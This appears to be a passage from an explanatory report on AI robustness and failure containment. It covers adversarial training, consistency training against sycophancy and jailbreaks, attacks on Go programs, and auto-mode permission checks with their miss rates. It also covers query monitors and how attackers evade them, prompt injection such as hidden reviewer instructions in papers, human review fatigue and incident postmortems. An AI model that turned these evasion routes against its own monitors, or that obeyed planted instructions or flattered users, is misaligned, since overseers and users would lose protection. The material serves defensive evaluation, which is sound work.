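Another approach perturbs the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, because gradient methods can change these by small amounts. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) applied this idea to the language models BERT and RoBERTa and reported gains in both ordinary accuracy and robustness, a more encouraging result than the losses on images. But a model trained to resist small shifts in embeddings may still fail on typos. A slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real text,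 while a typo can replace one token with three.

Recent work has focused on cues that shouldn't affect an answer, such as a user's opinion. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 found that when a user asked chat models whether they were sure, the models abandoned 10% to 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

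Consistency training tries to remove this sensitivity. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, writes the goal as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is a prompt, g adds an irrelevant cue and f is the model's answer. In one version, the developer:

1. gives the model a plain question and saves its answer;
2. adds a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B";
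3. trains the model to give the saved answer to the altered question.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They also tested their own method, which trains the model's internal activations to match those for the plain prompt. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but training on answers worked better against prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past the model's safeguards. The saved answers also come from the current model, so developers avoid training it on outdated ones.

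The weakness of consistency training is that if a model answers the plain question wrongly, it learns to give the same wrong answer more reliably. *Position* cites experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models that researchers had built to have known flaws.

Developers also have to decide what counts as irrelevant. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after a wrong answer gives the model a chance to correct it, which a model that always ignored the question would miss. The best target is probably a model that reconsiders when challenged but changes its answer only for a good reason, which is much harder to express as a rule about matching outputs.

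Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a widely held view that it comes from training on people's ratings, which reward agreement. An earlier study found it in large models before any such training, but a rerun of that test on OpenAI's models found little or none at that stage. If sycophancy is present before that training, changing the ratings won't remove it. Consistency training is practical in either case because it can be applied to the finished model.

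### A filter trained to catch every injury

The methods so far aim to reduce the share of inputs on which a model fails. Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, set the stricter goal of avoiding even one serious failure. They used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model wrote story continuations, and a classifier had to reject any in which somebody got hurt.

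Such failures rarely appeared in ordinary training data, so the researchers searched for them. People wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. Software then paraphrased these passages, and other people rewrote passages using a tool that helped them find effective changes. The researchers trained the classifier on the results and attacked it again.

After this training, people using the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The added robustness did not visibly reduce the classifier's accuracy on ordinary text.

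Doubling the time an attacker needs to find a failure is an improvement but falls far short of the goal. In four hours, one person with the tool would still find about nine failures, down from 18. The approach depends on the attacks covering every kind of failure that matters, and attackers' continued success shows that they didn't. The times also measure only how hard failures are to find on purpose, not how often they would appear in ordinary stories.

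### Go programs that lose to strange play

Go is a cleaner test, because nobody can dispute who won and every legal move is a valid input. KataGo, a leading Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat it. The most effective one uses a cyclic attack, in which KataGo ends up with a ring-shaped group of stones and doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the group.

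The attack still won when KataGo searched longer, examining up to ten million positions before each move. A member of the research team also learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the flaw wasn't specific to one program's weights.

KataGo's developers responded by adding games with such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence:

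- training on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness;
- repeated rounds in which one program learned to attack and the other learned to resist it;
- replacing the type of neural network.

Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea. A person who understood why the ring was in danger could presumably recognise the same threat in a new variation.

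A Go program should be easy to make robust, because the rules are fixed, it can play as many practice games as its developers have the computing power to run, and its average play is already superhuman. It is also narrow, though, and can't reason in words about why it lost. Its failure shows that a highly skilled program can still have a glaring weakness, but doesn't settle whether a more general system would overcome the weakness.

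### Why defences fail when attackers adapt

Many published defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them. *Auto-ART* describes a re-examination of more than 50 defences that found their original tests had overstated their robustness. One common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors.

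Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never changes the image. The measured robust accuracy is therefore as high as the ordinary accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. If the attacker shifts each pixel by the maximum allowed, say 0.03, about 30% of the pixels will cross a rounding boundary and change by 0.1. The average change across all pixels is then 0.03, the same as without the defence.

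*Auto-ART* notes that even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary and altered images, showed gradient masking under some settings.

Other defences usually work only against the kinds of attack they were trained on. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained a common image classifier on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric masks. This made it more robust to masks of a different shape but not to masks in new colours. *Auto-ART* also cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack. An exception is the largest model from Wang, Li and colleagues, which was trained only against attacks limited by the maximum norm but also beat earlier models trained that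 way by about 14 points against attacks limited by the Euclidean norm.

A sound evaluation therefore has to do more than run a standard attack:

- It states the threat model.
- It attacks the whole system, including any rounding, noise or filtering, and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- It uses several kinds of attack, including some that don't need gradients. If these succeed more often than the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading.
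- It checks that larger perturbations cause more errors and that an unlimited one causes errors on practically every input. If accuracy stays high when the attacker may replace the whole image, the attack is broken.
- It trains new adversaries against the finished defence, as Tseng and colleagues did.
- It reports the loss of ordinary accuracy.

A failed attack shows only that those particular attackers didn't succeed in the time they had. The standard attacks are still useful as a minimum test, because a defence that fails against them will also fail against better ones.

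### Whether capable models become robust unaided

Most of this work would be unnecessary if models automatically became more robust as they became more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says people working on AI safety have often assumed that they will. It argues the assumption is dangerous because many safety plans use one model to supervise another, and a supervisor that can be fooled gives little protection.

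Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Larger language models tend to lose less accuracy to typos and stray formatting. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models, mostly without any adversarial training, on photographs altered by changes such as masks, noise, blur and different styles. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in the rate at which these changes caused errors, and a tenfold increase in data with a 3.2-point drop. The two effects overlap because the larger models usually had more data. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the altered images, slightly fewer than models trained on about 155 times as much data.

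But these changes came from fixed procedures, and nobody searched for the change that would most mislead each model, so the results are useful evidence about edge cases but show little about how the models would handle a determined attacker. People also still did better than the models. Six volunteers recognised more than 93% of the masked images at every level of difficulty, while most of the models they were compared with got much worse even at the easiest level.

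The large gains in worst-case robustness came from combining scale with adversarial training, so they don't show that scale alone is enough. KataGo is the clearest evidence that it isn't, at least for a narrow system. Current vision-language models are far more general, but images designed to fool other models still mislead them.

Zimmerli and colleagues summarise earlier research that found language models do not consistently become more robust as they get larger. For a model of a given size, extra computing power currently helps attackers more than defenders. But larger models benefit more from defensive training, so the advantage could eventually shift to defenders if developers do this training.

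## Catching and containing failures in operation

Training leaves some failures in a model, so the rest of the product has to catch them or limit the damage. Eykholt and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers had set an almost impossible standard for defences by expecting the model to withstand every attack alone. The system around a deployed model can also restrict how many queries a user sends, look for suspicious patterns and lock accounts. If an attacker must get past all of these measures, none of them has to be perfect.

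One experiment put a monitor around a CIFAR-10 classifier to catch attackers who build adversarial examples by trial and error, which involves sending many nearly identical images in a row. The monitor compared each image with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar. Projected gradient descent succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor, but with it the attack succeeded before an alarm in only 41 trials against an ordinary network and 7 against an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training helped by raising the average number of queries an attack needed from about 7 to 21, which gave the monitor more chances to detect the attack.

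The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands, though a real user who uploads the same photo twice might trigger one. Attackers could evade it by sending enough harmless queries between their attack queries, or by preparing the image on a substitute model. It also can't catch edge cases, because a user who uploads one unusual photo doesn't send a suspicious sequence of queries.

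### Why agents are harder to contain

An agent acts directly, whereas an image classifier only returns a label for other software to use. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that each added capability makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous. He recommends planning as if the model were malicious, so that the tools it can use limit the damage it can do.

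This objection limits the system-level argument but doesn't defeat it. An assistant that books meetings doesn't need to delete files, but a coding agent that can run any command has few natural limits. Restricting actions also doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful. Rescorla describes hidden instructions, found in 18 research papers in 2025, that told AI reviewers to be positive. A model could have obeyed them without taking any forbidden action.

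### Cleaning the input

The first opportunity to prevent a failure comes before the model reads the query. Correcting the text takes little computing power but can change the question, as Zhu and colleagues' spell-checker did.

A more cautious method leaves the text alone and adds a warning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, screens web pages and files for prompt injections, instructions planted there to hijack the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test of this screening together with an automated check on the agent's actions. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested. But without these safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. At that rate, fewer than one of 720 attacks would succeed on average, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much the safeguards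 add.

### Asking several times

The software can also ask the model the same question several times and return the most common answer. If a yes/no question has a 10% elicitation probability for the wrong answer, the majority of five independent answers is wrong 0.9% of the time. If the elicitation probability is 60%, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

Voting therefore removes one-off mistakes but keeps consistent ones, such as gpt-oss-20b's trouble with the fraction 2/7. Generating five answers also takes five times as much computing power as generating one, and long answers are hard to compare. When the voters are different models, weak ones can outvote a strong one, as happened with the questions on Colombian law.

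*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an alternative to voting in which one model defends its answer step by step while another looks for weaknesses and accepts, challenges or rejects it. This can expose a faulty argument that a vote would miss, unless the second model makes the same mistake.

### Abstaining when uncertain

A system can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the harm of an error against the harm of declining.

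*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A selector g(x) is 1 if the system answers query x and 0 if it abstains. Then:

- coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, P(g(x) = 1);
- selective risk is the average loss on those queries, E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], where f(x) is the system's answer, y is the correct one and ℓ is the loss.

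If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 of them wrong has 80% coverage and 10% selective risk.

Most selectors compute an uncertainty score and answer only when it is below a threshold. A higher threshold gives more coverage but usually more errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold using questions with known answers. For each candidate threshold, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the highest threshold whose bound meets the target. This works for targets such as 5%, but a target of one error in a million would require millions of questions with known answers.

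The benefit of withholding low-confidence answers depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model checked its own answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When it answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 27.1%, compared with 36.9% when the score was based on the average probability of the answer's tokens. With the error rate held to 10%, self-checking let the model answer 46.3% of the questions, up from 0.9% with the average-probability score. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking helped less, and a score based on total probability did better.

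Having a model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold doesn't catch confident errors, such as GoogLeNet labeling an altered image of a panda "gibbon". The threshold can also fail under distribution shift. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its threshold on held-out questions and claims no guarantee for queries that differ from them.

### Checking the output

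A separate program can check an answer before the user sees it. When failures are rare, the main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and the check catches 99% of the harmful answers but also blocks 0.1% of the good ones. Each day it stops 990 harmful answers and about a million good ones. That may be acceptable if the harmful answers help someone build a weapon, but not if they contain minor arithmetic errors.

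For an agent, the output to check is often a command. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to decide whether each command may run. Anthropic reported that the second model missed 17% of a set of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with requests whose target or scope was ambiguous. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), external testing found a miss rate as high as 81%, and 36.8% of actions were outside the check's scope. For example, auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the second model. The 81% is a poor estimate for everyday use because deliberately ambiguous requests are harder than typical ones.

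The text of a command may not reveal what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which usually deletes temporary files. A file in the project defines exactly what it deletes, and in one version that includes the source code. Their system, Caper, therefore runs each command before deciding:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which sits in a sealed container without internet access.
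2. Run the command and record which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts.
3. Give a language model a summary of these effects and ask whether they fit the user's request.
4. Keep the result if they do. Otherwise, restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

On 682 tasks that could lead an agent to cause harm, the harmful-outcome rate was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of the others. Wu and colleagues also made a harmless version of each of these 102 tasks, with the same request and command. Caper blocked one of the harmless versions (1.0%), so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Caper's harmful-outcome rates are still far too high for an agent that runs thousands of risky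 commands.

### Limiting permissions

Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or a leaked password, which is why Caper blocks internet access while a command runs. A fixed limit like this works whatever caused the agent's mistake, so nobody has to predict the mistake in advance.

Limits also block useful work. A coding agent without internet access, for example, can't download a software package it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing (confining an agent to a restricted environment) safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users may then turn off the protection. In 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

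### Human review

A person can make the final decision, but people stop paying attention when nearly every request is harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. To test whether people would notice a bad one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

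Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own code at risk and may have been less careful than real users. Still, the test conditions are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

Review may work better when people make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of its individual permission requests, although some plan rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

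### The arithmetic of layers

Several imperfect checks can be very effective together if they miss different failures. If two checks each miss 1% of failures independently, both miss only 0.01% (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of harm that neither recognises. Both checks then miss 0.1% of failures for that reason. Each misses another 0.9% independently, so both miss a further 0.008% or so by chance (0.009 × 0.009). Together they miss about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as much as independent checks would. A third check with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 0.10%, so it is far more useful to find one that fails for different reasons.

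Anthropic's study makes it possible to measure this overlap for people and auto mode:

| | Testers blocked the command | Testers approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. Two independent checks with the same miss rates would have reduced it to 9.5%.

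### Staged release

A developer can limit the damage from a new version by releasing it to a small share of users first. By the rule of three, it takes about three million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. A service that receives a billion queries a day and sends 1% of them to the new version would reach that number in about seven hours. The new version would fail three times on average in that period, compared with about 300 times if everyone had received it at once.

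Someone still has to recognise the failure. If users notice and report only one in 100 failures, the same confidence requires 300 million queries, or 30 days of traffic. Seven hours of traffic may also miss evening users in some countries and failures that take time to develop.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such failure. In March 2026, the company released a change to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn after such a break, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and in-house use. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days and promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with a "soak period" in which the change runs for a while before wider release.

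### Monitoring, rollback and patches

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure in operation in unusual detail. On 5 August 2025, the company began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed traffic made the problem much more common, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

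Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first and runs benchmarks, but its tests didn't detect the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling it out to all platforms two weeks later.

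User reports, especially those with specific examples, helped Anthropic isolate the faults. A useful incident report therefore includes the query, the answer and the time, so that engineers can reproduce the failure and match it to a recent change. The company also decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Both reports and quality tests may miss a harm that the user can't see, such as an agent's attack on another company.

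Once a developer recognises a failure, the quickest remedy is often to roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A rollback also restores the old version's faults, and it can't undo what the new version has already done. A patch can remove the fault itself, but it takes longer and may cause new failures.

Anthropic also reported a fault that came from such a patch. In December 2024, the company had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August 2025, it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes made the software choose from completely wrong tokens. Anthropic had to roll back the change.

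Patches to safeguards can have the same problem. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that it missed. On new attacks, the strengthened version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. If the old version missed 12 of 100 attacks, the new one would catch about six of those and miss about two others. Developers therefore have to test a patch on cases the old version handled correctly as well as on the reported failure, for example by replaying real conversations before release.

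### Where to spend limited effort

Developers can't fix every failure, so it helps to rank failures by expected loss. Raff and colleagues define the risk from an attack as its probability multiplied by its cost. Treating reversibility separately makes this more useful, because some measures prevent failures while others, such as backups, make them easier to undo.

If an agent carries out N actions a month and each fails with probability p, the expected monthly loss is

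N × p × (r × u + (1 − r) × c),

where r is the share of failures that someone can undo, u is the cost of undoing one, and c is the cost of one that nobody can undo. The value of r may depend on who caused the failure. Raff and colleagues note that an honest borrower may return a loan approved by mistake, while a fraudster may move the money abroad.

As an example, suppose a company's coding agent runs a million commands a month, with these invented figures:

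| Failure | Probability per command | Share undone | Cost of undoing | Cost if not undone | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edit to a source file | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | $5 | $500 | $9,950 |
| Deleted customer records | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | $2,000 | $50,000 | $68,000 |
| Published customer data | 1 in a million | 0% | – | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Data leaks have the highest expected loss, but the company should also compare what each remedy would save with what it would cost:

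- Better backups for $4,000 a month raise the share of recovered records from 90% to 99%. They save $43,200, or about $11 for each dollar spent.
- Blocking uploads to unapproved addresses costs $20,000 a month in maintenance and lost work. If it prevents 90% of data leaks, it saves $180,000, or $9 for each dollar.
- Halving the number of bad edits through extra training saves about $5,000. If the training costs $30,000 a month, it isn't worth buying for this purpose.

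The company should buy the backups first and then block the uploads, even though data leaks are the larger risk. The estimate for leaks is also the least certain, because a month of testing might not include any leaks. If the true probability is one in ten million, blocking uploads saves only $18,000 a month, slightly less than it costs.

Expected loss is a poor guide when a single failure could kill someone or bankrupt the company, because savings elsewhere can't make up for it. In such cases, a fixed prohibition may be better than a calculation based on an uncertain probability. For example, auto mode's check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
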